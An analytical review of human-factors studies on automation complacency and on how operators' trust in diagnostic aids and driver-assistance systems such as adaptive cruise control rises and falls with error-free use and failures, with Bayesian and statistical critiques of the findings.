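In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind, with a penalty for each departure from it. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. (In the simpler calculation above, this happens whenever a failure is worth more than 30 glances, because one should then look every ten seconds with either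 version of the automation.) By this standard, people who changed how they divided their attention when reliability changed were making a mistake.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, as the complacency explanation would predict, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement does not fit complacency, because people lulled into neglect by good automation should get worse over time.

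The improvement is a fair objection to the idea that complacency grows steadily with exposure, but a weaker objection to the claim that people were complacent at all. People can improve and still fall short of the standard, and practice at steering would leave them more attention for the gauges even if their opinion of the automation never changed.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accepted much of Moray and Inagaki's point. Their definition of complacency includes such a standard and adds that falling short of it must have an observable effect on performance. But they thought the experiments still had value even though a perfect rate is difficult to calculate. Experimenters can compare people using automation with people doing the same task by hand, or choose a task in which the necessary checks are clear. In a simulated plant, for example, an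 operator may need to consult a known set of readings to confirm an automated diagnosis, and the experimenter can record whether she does.

Manual performance is a usable but debatable standard of comparison, because a person who has to find all 16 faults in ten minutes has good reason to look more often than one who has to find two. Automation is meant to reduce checking to some degree, so treating manual performance as the target would make almost any use of automation count as complacent.

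Comparing the constant and variable groups avoids part of this problem, because both had automation, the same instructions and the same other tasks. The comparison still doesn't show which group checked the automation at the right rate. The variable group may have checked too often, but it caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at steering or managing fuel, so it is hard to argue that the constant group had good reason to miss them. With only about a dozen people in each group, slightly worse performance on the other tasks could have gone unnoticed, but it would have to be weighed against a large difference in detection.

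A standard based on how often people look also misses the failures they look at without noticing. In another experiment reviewed by Singh and colleagues, Parasuraman's group moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people missed the automation's failures just as they had before. The researchers concluded that the problem was attention, not just where people looked. Thackray and Touchstone's films of students staring at the display while missing a conflict support the same conclusion. Judged by the number of glances, nearly all of those students would have seemed diligent.

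## How a first failure changes trust after error-free use

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how thoroughly people checked automated diagnoses in a simulated plant, where a known set of readings could confirm each diagnosis. They varied how many correct diagnoses people received before a wrong one, and whether people had already encountered a wrong one.

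### A standard for checking

The task simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which normally keeps the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. She controls the affected part by hand during the repair, which takes a minute. If she orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and she has to continue the manual control until she gets it right. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

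A diagnostic aid names the cause of each fault and carries out the repair once the operator confirms its diagnosis. She can check the diagnosis first by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then shows its readings for ten seconds. Manzey and his co-workers analysed the task to find which readings she would need to be certain whether the diagnosis was right. Simple faults required two readings, harder ones three or four, and the hardest two readings and two test interventions in the system. The checking score was the share of these steps that a person completed before ordering a repair.

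The main experiment, the second of two in the paper, tested 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the students first spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day. They were introduced to the aid on the third day. It made no mistakes in a short practice run, but the researchers warned the students that it was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

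The researchers then divided the students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All four groups then received a run of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect two and a half hours of work so that nobody would guess when the session would end.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Correct diagnoses in a row | Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end |
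|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

### One wrong diagnosis against 20 correct ones

The researchers used a ten-point scale to track trust in the two groups that worked for two hours. Trust was already fairly high after the practice run. In the group that had not yet experienced a failure, it rose further as the aid made 20 correct diagnoses. The aid then made one wrong diagnosis, and trust fell to slightly below its starting level.

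In the group that experienced a failure at the start, trust was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for one failure. This number is very approximate because they asked about trust only before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. Their last rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses. They also had no rating from immediately after the early failure, so trust may have initially fallen further than they recorded.

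Trust recovered after the early failure, but checking stayed high. Students who had met an early failure completed 97.4 per cent of the necessary checking steps when the aid was right, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had not. The second group therefore skipped about three times as many steps (8.0 per cent against 2.6). Neither group's score changed significantly over the two hours.

The researchers had expected two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, people check less, nothing bad happens, and so they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more, and this effect is stronger. The trust ratings fit both loops, but the checking scores fit only the second, because 20 correct diagnoses did not measurably reduce checking in either group. Participants who had met no failure checked a little less from the start and stayed at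 that level.

The students' errors show the same imbalance. Nine of the 44 who had not met a failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is only just statistically significant, and one more error in the second group would have made it non-significant. The length of the correct run made no significant difference. Among students meeting their first failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. With 22 students in each group, the rough 95 per cent interval runs from 37 percentage points fewer errors after the longer run to 10 points more, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate harmful effect.

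One early failure may have taught these students so much because they could not overlook it. A student who ordered the wrong repair still had to deal with the alarm and control the capsule by hand. In the engine-gauge experiments, by contrast, a fault that nobody noticed went away after ten seconds.

### Checking everything and still getting it wrong

Students with a perfect checking score could still miss a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of them had skipped necessary steps, and five had looked at everything they needed. The researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although they had just looked at a reading that was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted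 the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

The paper's first experiment had pointed the same way. In that one, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong one, and 11 of these had made every necessary check. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. (Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.)

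The first experiment also shows that a fall in checking can be harmless. Over two hours with the aid, students looked at fewer of the useful but non-essential readings but kept making about 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks. If the researchers had counted only total clicks, they might have mistaken this gain in efficiency for growing complacency.

In this first experiment, 43 per cent of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, but in the second only 14 per cent did so after a similar run of correct ones. Earlier studies from the same laboratory, using this kind of task, found rates of 21 and 75 per cent. These rates vary too much for any of them to be a good estimate of how often operators in general would follow a first wrong diagnosis. The comparison between groups within the second experiment is more useful.

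### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Manzey's group built on an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

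Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients, which round to:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T(t) is trust on trial t, from 1 to 10. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (a pump 15 per cent off its setting) to 4 (35 per cent off), or zero if there is no fault. Trust on the present trial depends on trust on the previous trial, and on performance and faults on both trials.

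Suppose the largest fault occurs once and also lowers performance by 20 percentage points. Trust falls by 0.740 × 4 + 0.062 × 20, or 4.2 points. If the next trials go normally, trust is 0.9 points below its old level after one trial, 0.5 after two and 0.3 after three. Most of the recovery comes in the first normal trial, and the rest takes several more. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on the same plant, also reports that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

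Under the equation, trust settles at about 9.1 if the plant runs without faults at 80 per cent performance. Each trial closes 43 per cent of the remaining gap, so five trials close about 94 per cent of the initial gap. An operator with 1,000 fault-free trials would therefore have practically the same trust as one with 20, and would lose the same amount after a fault.

According to Raeth and Reising, Lee and Moray tested for a longer memory by adding earlier trials to the equation, but it did not fit the ratings any better. Their participants were new to the plant and stopped after 60 trials, so the ratings could not show whether years of experience make a difference. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to predict how fighter pilots would use automation, thought that experienced pilots would take more of the past into account. They replaced the single previous trial with an average over many, but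 tested this only in a computer simulation, without pilots.

In the pasteurisation plant, people's behaviour was closely related to the trust they reported. Lee found that trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual biases together accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. People also monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it. In the spacecraft, trust recovered without a matching fall in checking. This may be because the spacecraft students were told to check every diagnosis, whereas people in the plant could choose between manual and automatic control.

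### A car that pulls over

Trust recovered even faster in the two driving-simulator experiments that Kraus and colleagues report in *The More You Know*. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while a car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Halfway through, the automation malfunctioned for 16 of them. All participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Among the 16, trust averaged 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 just after it and 5.74 after one more manoeuvre without trouble. By the last manoeuvre it averaged 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group that had no malfunction. That difference could easily be due to chance.

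This failure was mild. The car gave a visual and an audible signal, indicated, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. The driver did not have to detect the failure herself, unlike an operator who receives a wrong diagnosis that looks like all the others. She learned that the automation could break down, but also that it could do so safely. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how trust would recover after a car steered towards a barrier without warning.

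All of the drivers had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so this was not their first. In the second experiment, with 47 people, some drivers had not practised with a malfunction. Their trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 at their first malfunction and was back to 5.55 one manoeuvre later. Others had practised with a malfunction and learned what could cause one, such as light reflecting off the side of a white lorry. Their trust hardly changed (5.75, then 5.67).

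The two experiments suggest that the explanation helped more than the practice. In the first experiment, people practised with an unexplained malfunction and still lost trust at the next one. But the groups in the second experiment had only 11 to 13 people each, and the comparison is between separate experiments. Kraus and colleagues also measured only drivers' self-reported trust, so it is unknown whether anyone watched the road more carefully afterwards.

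### What error-free use can justify

Some growth in trust is simply learning. Suppose a person knows nothing about a system and treats every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the system's reliability is constant and each use is independent, then after n uses without an error, her best estimate of the chance that the next use will go well is

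(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next use will succeed is 50 per cent before the first use, 95.5 per cent after 20 error-free uses and 99.9 per cent after 1,000. If a failure follows n error-free uses, the estimate becomes (n + 1) / (n + 3).

| Error-free uses | Estimated reliability | Estimate after one failure | Further error-free uses to regain the old estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
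| 5 | 85.7% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 20 | 95.5% | 91.3% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1,001 |

Someone whose trust rises in line with the second column is learning from the evidence, even if she comes to trust the system far more than she did on the first day. Whether she can also reasonably check less depends on how bad a missed failure would be. If it would be as bad as having to do 100 checks, checking is worthwhile as long as the risk of failure is above one in 100. It would therefore be complacent to stop checking after 20 good uses, when the risk is one in 22, but not after 1,000, when it is one in 1,002.

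A person can have good reason to trust an aid and still be complacent when the rules require a check every time. The spacecraft students were supposed to check every diagnosis. After 20 correct diagnoses, a student had good reason to trust the aid more than she had at the beginning, but she was still supposed to check the next one.

By the same formula, it was also reasonable for the students to keep checking after an early failure. The order of events doesn't affect the result. A person who has seen one failure and 20 successes should estimate the risk of failure at 8.7 per cent, about twice the 4.5 per cent for someone who has seen only the 20 successes. Two hours later, the first person still has a reason to check more carefully and to trust the aid somewhat less, as Manzey's students did. The formula leaves out what the researchers had told the students about the aid, so it can't be used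 to calculate exactly how much they should have trusted it.

### One failure after 20 uses, and one after 1,000

A first failure roughly doubles the estimated risk of failure, whether it comes after 20 error-free uses or 1,000. But it lowers estimated reliability by about four percentage points after 20 uses and by only a tenth of a point after 1,000. A person who lost as much trust after 1,000 error-free uses as another person did after 20 would be overreacting, provided that the system had not changed.

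The system might have changed, however. A software update can introduce an error, or a sensor can wear out. Suppose the person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the system has recently become much worse and now fails one time in ten. A failure after 20 good uses raises this chance only to about 2 per cent, because it would not be very surprising even if nothing had changed. After 1,000 good uses, a failure would be very surprising if nothing had changed, so the chance rises to about 50 per cent. Her estimate of the risk on the next use should then rise from about 0.2 per cent, which already allows for a possible change, to about 5 per cent.

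A first failure after long error-free use should only slightly change an operator's estimate of how reliable the system has been, but it can be strong evidence that something has changed. A sensible response would be to return to careful checking until she knows whether it has. Experiments with 20 correct diagnoses or a few dozen trials can't show whether people respond this way. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that such effects usually develop over months and years in the real world, while laboratory studies have to simulate them in a few hours.

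### Are people too hard on failures?

Yang and colleagues describe the stronger effect of failures as a negativity bias, but the finding that one failure outweighs many successes is not by itself evidence of a bias, because a rational learner would show the same pattern. If she currently thinks a system is right with probability p, a failure should lower her estimate by p / (1 − p) times as much as a success would raise it. After 20 error-free uses, this ratio is 21.

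Yang's group measured how much an aid's failures and successes changed trust when failures were common. They showed 75 people pictures and later asked which of two they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. In comparisons that differed only in whether the aid was right, failures had about three times the effect of successes.

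For a learner who knew the aid's reliability fairly well, the ratio should be 2.3 at 70 per cent, 4 at 80 and 9 at 90. People's average response was therefore not excessive, and with the best aid a rational learner would have reacted more one-sidedly. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, so people may not have adjusted their reactions to how rare failures were. (This treats a trust rating as if it were an estimate of reliability, which is only roughly true.)

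They found one reaction that is harder to justify. When people had first chosen correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

Failures don't always lower trust, though. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge with the help of an aid whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, over 300 trials with feedback after each. For one group, the aid was perfect for the first 50 trials and then became 10 percentage points less reliable every 50 trials, until it was right only half the time. The other group had the same levels in reverse. Trust did not change significantly over the experiment in either group, even when the initially perfect aid began to make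 mistakes. People who started with the perfect aid trusted the aid more throughout.

By the end, both groups had seen an aid that was right on three-quarters of the trials. A learner who assumed constant reliability would have trusted the two aids equally, and one who allowed for change would have preferred the aid that had improved. These participants seem to have relied heavily on their first impression. They were online workers doing a low-stakes task, which may explain why a few wrong answers mattered less to them than a wrong diagnosis did to the engineering students.

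*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an earlier version of this experiment, which gave no feedback and recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Trust again did not change significantly, but people tended to switch more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. A questionnaire alone would have given the wrong idea of people's reliance both here and in the spacecraft experiment, where trust recovered but checking stayed the same.

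## Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) manages a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. Matthias Beggiato, a psychologist at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, and his colleagues used it to study how long trust keeps changing as people repeatedly use the same system on real roads.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used ACC. Each driver read about it in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Five drives covered 185 km and took three and a half hours, so one drive took about 42 minutes and all ten took about seven hours, roughly what a commuter might drive in four weeks.

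Over the ten drives, the researchers tracked how much the drivers trusted the system, how far they accepted it (roughly, how willing they were to have and use it) and how well they thought they could operate it. They also used a questionnaire to track each driver's mental model, meaning the driver's beliefs about what the system can and cannot do.

### Where the ratings levelled off

Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off at about the fifth, with no marked fall along the way, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, recount. Acceptance settled sooner, at about the second drive, according to Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. (Beggiato and colleagues' own summary gives only the fifth drive, as the point after which everything was stable.)

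Trust in a real car therefore seemed to settle within three and a half hours. In Mbelekani and Bengler's five-phase scheme, these drivers were still in their first encounter with the system and had months of building trust ahead of them. The scheme may be too slow for a system as simple as ACC. The ratings may also have stopped changing before the drivers had finished learning.

One reason to suspect this is that the route never changed. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations in which a driver has seen how the system behaves, not just by hours or kilometres. By that measure, someone who has driven the same wide motorway bend fifty times is still inexperienced. Beggiato's drivers met a range of bends, speeds and weather, but by the fifth drive they had probably seen most of what the route contained. A sixth drive on a mountain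 road might have changed their trust again.

### The power law of learning

Beggiato and colleagues found that trust, acceptance and learning all followed the power law of learning. This is a common pattern in which people change quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so that each doubling of practice closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. A simple version is

share of total change completed by drive n = 1 − n^(−c)

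Here the total change is the difference between the rating after the first drive and the level the ratings would eventually reach, and c sets how quickly they approach it. Each doubling of the number of drives halves the remaining gap if c is 1, but closes only 29 per cent of it if c is 0.5.

| Drive | Change completed, c = 1 | Change completed, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% |
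| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |

Both values of c are illustrations, not estimates from the drivers' ratings. The formula also leaves out any change during the first drive, when most of the learning in this study took place.

A curve of this kind never quite levels off. If c is 0.5, almost a third of the change is still to come after drive ten. A researcher who stops there would have trouble noticing, because she doesn't know what value the curve is approaching. She can see only how much of the change up to drive ten had happened by drive five, which is 89 per cent if c is 1 and 81 per cent if c is 0.5. The two curves look much alike over ten drives, although the curve with c at 0.5 has about three times as much change left.

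With only 15 drivers, the late change would also be hard to detect. If trust eventually rises by one point on a seven-point scale and c is 0.5, it rises by 0.13 points between drives five and ten. If the change in individual drivers' ratings between those two drives has a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the average change is 0.5 / √15, which is also about 0.13. A study of this size would find a significant rise only about one time in six. The remaining 0.32 points of the rise would come after the study had ended.

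Whether the plateau is real depends on the shape of the curve. In the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to trust in their pasteurisation plant, each trial closes 43 per cent of the remaining gap. If one drive counted as one trial, 99 per cent of the change would be over by drive ten, and the plateau would be real.

None of this shows that the drivers' trust was still rising, because their ratings would also be flat if it had stopped changing. Breaks between drives make the ratings harder to interpret, since people may lose a little trust from one session to the next, as Nkusi and colleagues found in a simulator. Telling slow change from no change would require many more drives or drivers, preferably both.

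### What drivers knew beforehand

The drivers on the road had all read about the system's limits first, and this seems to have mattered. In his dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato concludes that trust grows along the power law when drivers' experience matches their expectations. Part of the evidence is a simulator experiment that he and Josef Krems published in 2013 as *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*.

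Beggiato and Krems divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, which would take about an hour and a half in total at motorway speeds. They all used an identical ACC system that could not handle certain situations. One group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised description that omitted the problems, and the third read an over-critical description that added problems which never occurred.

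Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the correctly informed group, even though these drivers encountered the system's problems. They also rose in the group given the over-critical description, from a lower starting point. In the group given the idealised description, trust and acceptance fell steadily and did not recover.

All three groups drove the same car on the same road, so the system's problems can't explain why trust rose in two groups and fell in the other. A driver who has read that the system struggles in a certain situation, and then sees it struggle there, learns that the description was accurate, while a driver given the idealised description learns that it was wrong and may wonder what else it left out. This agrees with Kraus's finding that trust hardly fell when drivers already knew what could cause a malfunction. Manzey's students had heard only that their diagnostic aid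 was imperfect, and they lost trust when it failed. A general warning may protect trust less than a specific one because it doesn't tell people when to expect trouble.

Beggiato and Krems also measured behaviour by recording how often people completed a visual search task while driving. They assumed that a driver who expects a risky situation will stop working on the side task. Correctly informed drivers did this as such situations arose. Drivers given the idealised description did it only after they had met a problem once, and then in similar situations on later drives.

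Beggiato treats the idealised group's falling trust as a drawback, and for a manufacturer it is one. But as their trust fell, these drivers became more careful where they needed to be, so their trust probably became better calibrated. However, each of them first had to run into a problem unprepared, which is much less acceptable on a real motorway.

### Limits that never came up

In both studies, limits that drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. A driver who reads that ACC may malfunction in heavy snow, for example, may no longer think of snow as a problem by her tenth trip in dry weather. The car would not necessarily remind her, because a driver can reach a limit without warning even if the manual describes it. *Pleasure in using adaptive cruise control* (2016) reports that Swedish drivers in a focus group described ACC losing track of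 the car ahead on a bend and accelerating.

Meanwhile, the drivers in the road study reported knowing more and more about how to operate ACC. They may well have been right about the buttons and following distances, but a rising self-rating can hide the loss of the knowledge that matters most in an emergency.

This forgetting differs from the growth of trust through error-free use, which can be justified. Ten good drives in dry weather are evidence about dry weather, but they don't change the risk in snow. In the simulator, drivers given the over-critical description were right to stop expecting the extra problems, which did not exist, whereas the drivers on the road were forgetting real limits. The two cases look the same to the driver because the predicted problem doesn't appear in either.

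By the second simulator drive, after perhaps half an hour of use, people were already less alert to the problems that had not occurred. Beggiato recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of the limits they haven't encountered, for instance on the dashboard display.

Longer ownership may correct some of this. In Larsson's survey of 131 Volvo owners, also cited in *Pleasure in using adaptive cruise control*, drivers with more experience of ACC were more likely to say that it had limits. This would fit with owners gradually meeting more bends, weather and traffic than a test route offers. But the survey compared different people at one time, and those who use ACC most may have known more about it from the start.

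### Steady trust and changing behaviour

Drivers' behavior could have kept changing even if their trust did stop changing by the fifth drive. In *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads*, Pereira, Beggiato and Petzoldt (2015) had 15 people drive a fixed course nine times. On the urban roads, experience changed both how much of the time drivers used ACC and how often they chose the shortest following distance. The researchers concluded that how long people take to master a system's functions depends on the kind of road. An overall effect of experience doesn't show whether behavior kept changing after the fifth drive, but the study does show that it is too simple to assume a single point at which a driver's behavior settles.

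Nkusi and colleagues describe the ten-drive study as one of attitudes, which leaves open how drivers' behaviour changed and whether they became less safe. The study did record how much drivers used ACC, but use is only part of reliance. A driver can switch the system on for the same share of every trip and watch the road a little less each time. ACC still requires the driver to steer, which forces her to look ahead. Systems that also steer remove that requirement, and how people behave with them over months of ordinary driving is a separate question.

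Steady trust can also be too high or too low. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi and colleagues had 15 people drive with ACC in a simulator over ten days, using a system that was 100, 50 or 0 per cent reliable. Trust rose over time among drivers with the fully reliable version, but drivers' trust often did not match their system's reliability.

In an emergency, a driver's understanding of adaptive cruise control (ACC) may matter more than their trust in it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) put 26 people, some of whom already used ACC, into a critical situation in a simulator. Users' mental models affected how they reacted when ACC failed, but their trust had no detectable effect. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, the finding suggests that drivers forgetting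 limits they haven't encountered is more of a concern than a stable trust rating is a reassurance.

### When the first session misleads

Trust and behaviour both kept changing in a study of a more intrusive system. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) tested 42 drivers in a simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers had to overtake slower cars, and four times in each session's test drives, another vehicle was dangerously close in the lane they were entering. In most of these situations, the system sounded an alarm and stiffened the steering wheel, but the driver could overcome the resistance. If the other vehicle was in the blind spot, the system took over the steering entirely.

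In the first week, people drove without the system. In the second, they read a two-page description and practised briefly before the test. The third and fourth weeks each added half an hour of training, first with an illustrated manual and then with practice drives and an instructor.

| Week | Crashes in 168 hazards | Average largest steering angle (radians) | Average braking reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
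| 1, no system | 77 | 0.10 | 1.63 s |
| 2, first use | 26 | 0.18 | 1.01 s |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.79 s |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.67 s |

(Muslim and Itoh counted a crash whenever the two vehicles came within one second of colliding, so some of these were very close misses.)

If the experiment had ended after the second week, it would have shown that the system prevented many crashes but made people steer more wildly, and that they did not trust it much. Two weeks later, the wild steering and the crashes had stopped. Near-crashes also fell, but 21 still occurred in the final week, 18 of them in the blind-spot situation, where the system steered but the driver still controlled the speed.

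Trust rose in the third week and dipped in the fourth, though the dip just missed statistical significance. Drivers' ratings of their own understanding and of the system's effectiveness kept rising. Muslim and Itoh interpret the dip as better calibration, partly because drivers' trust ratings also became more alike. That is possible, but similar ratings don't show that drivers had settled on the right level of trust, and it is odd for trust to become more accurate by falling in the only week when nobody crashed.

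A larger problem is that training and exposure increased together. Every driver went through the four stages in the same order, so, as Muslim and Itoh acknowledge, the improvement could have come from the lessons, from longer use of the system or from meeting the same four hazards repeatedly. A second group that came back every week without further training would have separated the effect of the lessons from the other two.

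The drivers could not learn from crashes in the usual way either, because the simulator did not let them see or feel a collision. A driver could make a serious mistake and carry on without knowing it, as with the engine gauges that quietly returned to normal. The system was supposed to work every time, so the four weeks show how people learn to cooperate with reliable automation. They do not show how the same people would have reacted if it had failed in a fifth week.

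## Five simulated commutes with and without system limits

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had 45 people make five 25-minute drives through a simulated city in a partially automated car over 9 to 13 days. Unlike Muslim and Itoh, they let the system fail, after giving people four drives to get used to the car.

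One group of 22 drivers encountered no system limits. The other 23 drivers encountered five in each drive, and the car announced each time that they had to take over. In the fifth drive, both groups also encountered an automation failure that the car did not announce.

Five limits in 25 minutes is 12 an hour, the same rate at which the more reliable engine-gauge automation failed in Parasuraman's experiment. By the start of the last drive, the second group had taken control 20 times. The frequent limits might have reminded them that the car could not handle everything, so they kept watching. Or they might have learned to wait for an announcement, which would have made them slower when none came.

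### The failure in the fifth drive

| | No limits (22 drivers) | Five limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened late | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Critically late, among these | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered system limits did better on all three measures, so there is no sign that they had learned to wait for an announcement. But the groups were small. The difference in late interventions is 21 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 3 points in the other direction to 45 points. If the limits made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The study would have needed about 60 drivers per group to detect a true difference of this size four times in five.

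The critically late interventions are harder to compare, because the figures of 8 of 19 and 4 of 15 exclude drivers who reacted in time. Including those drivers gives 36 per cent without limits and 17 per cent with them, and the interval around that difference also includes zero. One more collision in the group with limits would have made the two groups equal on collisions. Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap and every critically late driver is also counted as late.

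Even if the difference is real, the limits may not have caused it. Nkusi and colleagues tested the two groups in different months, so the groups may have differed in who signed up or in how the sessions ran. If the limits did help, they may have done so by giving drivers practice at taking control. A driver who has taken control 20 times knows where to put her hands and feet, and she may react faster to a failure without watching the road any more closely.

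The more striking number may be that 34 of the 45 drivers intervened late. Nobody met the failure in the first drive, so we can't tell whether nearly two hours of getting used to the car caused the delay. The failure may have been hard to notice, in which case drivers new to the car would have been late too.

### What the gaze monitor allowed

The total time drivers spent looking away from the road did not change significantly over the five drives. At face value, this suggests that repeated use did no harm.

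However, a gaze monitor limited how much drivers could look away. If they wanted to look away more by the fifth drive, the monitor would have hidden at least part of the change. The result helps predict how drivers behave in cars with a similar monitor, but it is weak evidence that they remained as inclined to watch the road.

The total time a driver spends looking away can also stay the same while the length of her glances changes. Suppose she looks away for 30 seconds in a 25-minute drive, either in thirty one-second glances or in three ten-second ones. In both cases, a failure at a random moment has a 2 per cent chance of beginning while she is looking away. If it does, she will look back after an average of half a second with the one-second glances and five seconds with the ten-second ones.

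### Events or exposure?

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the events drivers encounter shape their adaptation more than exposure does. A 2025 review by some of the same researchers had made a similar argument. The Munich group is more cautious in *Trust in automated driving systems*, TUM's short statement about that review, which says that duration alone does not shape trust and mental models, and that the sequence and perceived quality of use also matter.

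The cautious version of the claim is easy to accept, because Beggiato and Krems had already shown that drivers who spent the same number of hours in the same car could gain or lose trust, depending on whether the car behaved as they had been told it would. The stronger version depends on comparing two effects, and the Munich experiment measured only one of them properly.

Both groups had the same amount of exposure before the failure, so comparing them can show whether system limits matter but not whether exposure does. Estimating the effect of exposure on responses to a failure would have required some drivers to experience the failure earlier. The researchers could compare trust and gaze between the first and fifth drives, although the monitor restricted the gaze measure.

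The ranges also differed, with the number of limits running from none to about 25 and exposure from 25 minutes to just over two hours. Suppose a real car reaches a limit once every ten hours. A commuter who uses it for 250 hours a year would take a year to meet 25 limits, which is as many as the Munich drivers met in five drives. It would not be surprising if a year's worth of events had more effect than two hours of driving, but that wouldn't show that events matter more than a year of driving.

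Outside the laboratory, the amount people drive and the number of events they meet are hard to separate. People who drive more meet more events, and even an uneventful drive gives them evidence about the car.

I therefore think the Munich results are a reason to record what happens to drivers as well as how long they drive, but they don't suggest that exposure matters little.

### A week of commutes in Nottingham

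Exposure more clearly affected where people looked when nothing stopped them from looking away. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make a 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway, and the participant drove for about five minutes at each end. This was conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the driver may do other things but must take over when prompted.

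The researchers told people to bring whatever they would want on such a journey. Over 80 per cent used their phones, and others read or worked on laptops. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday.

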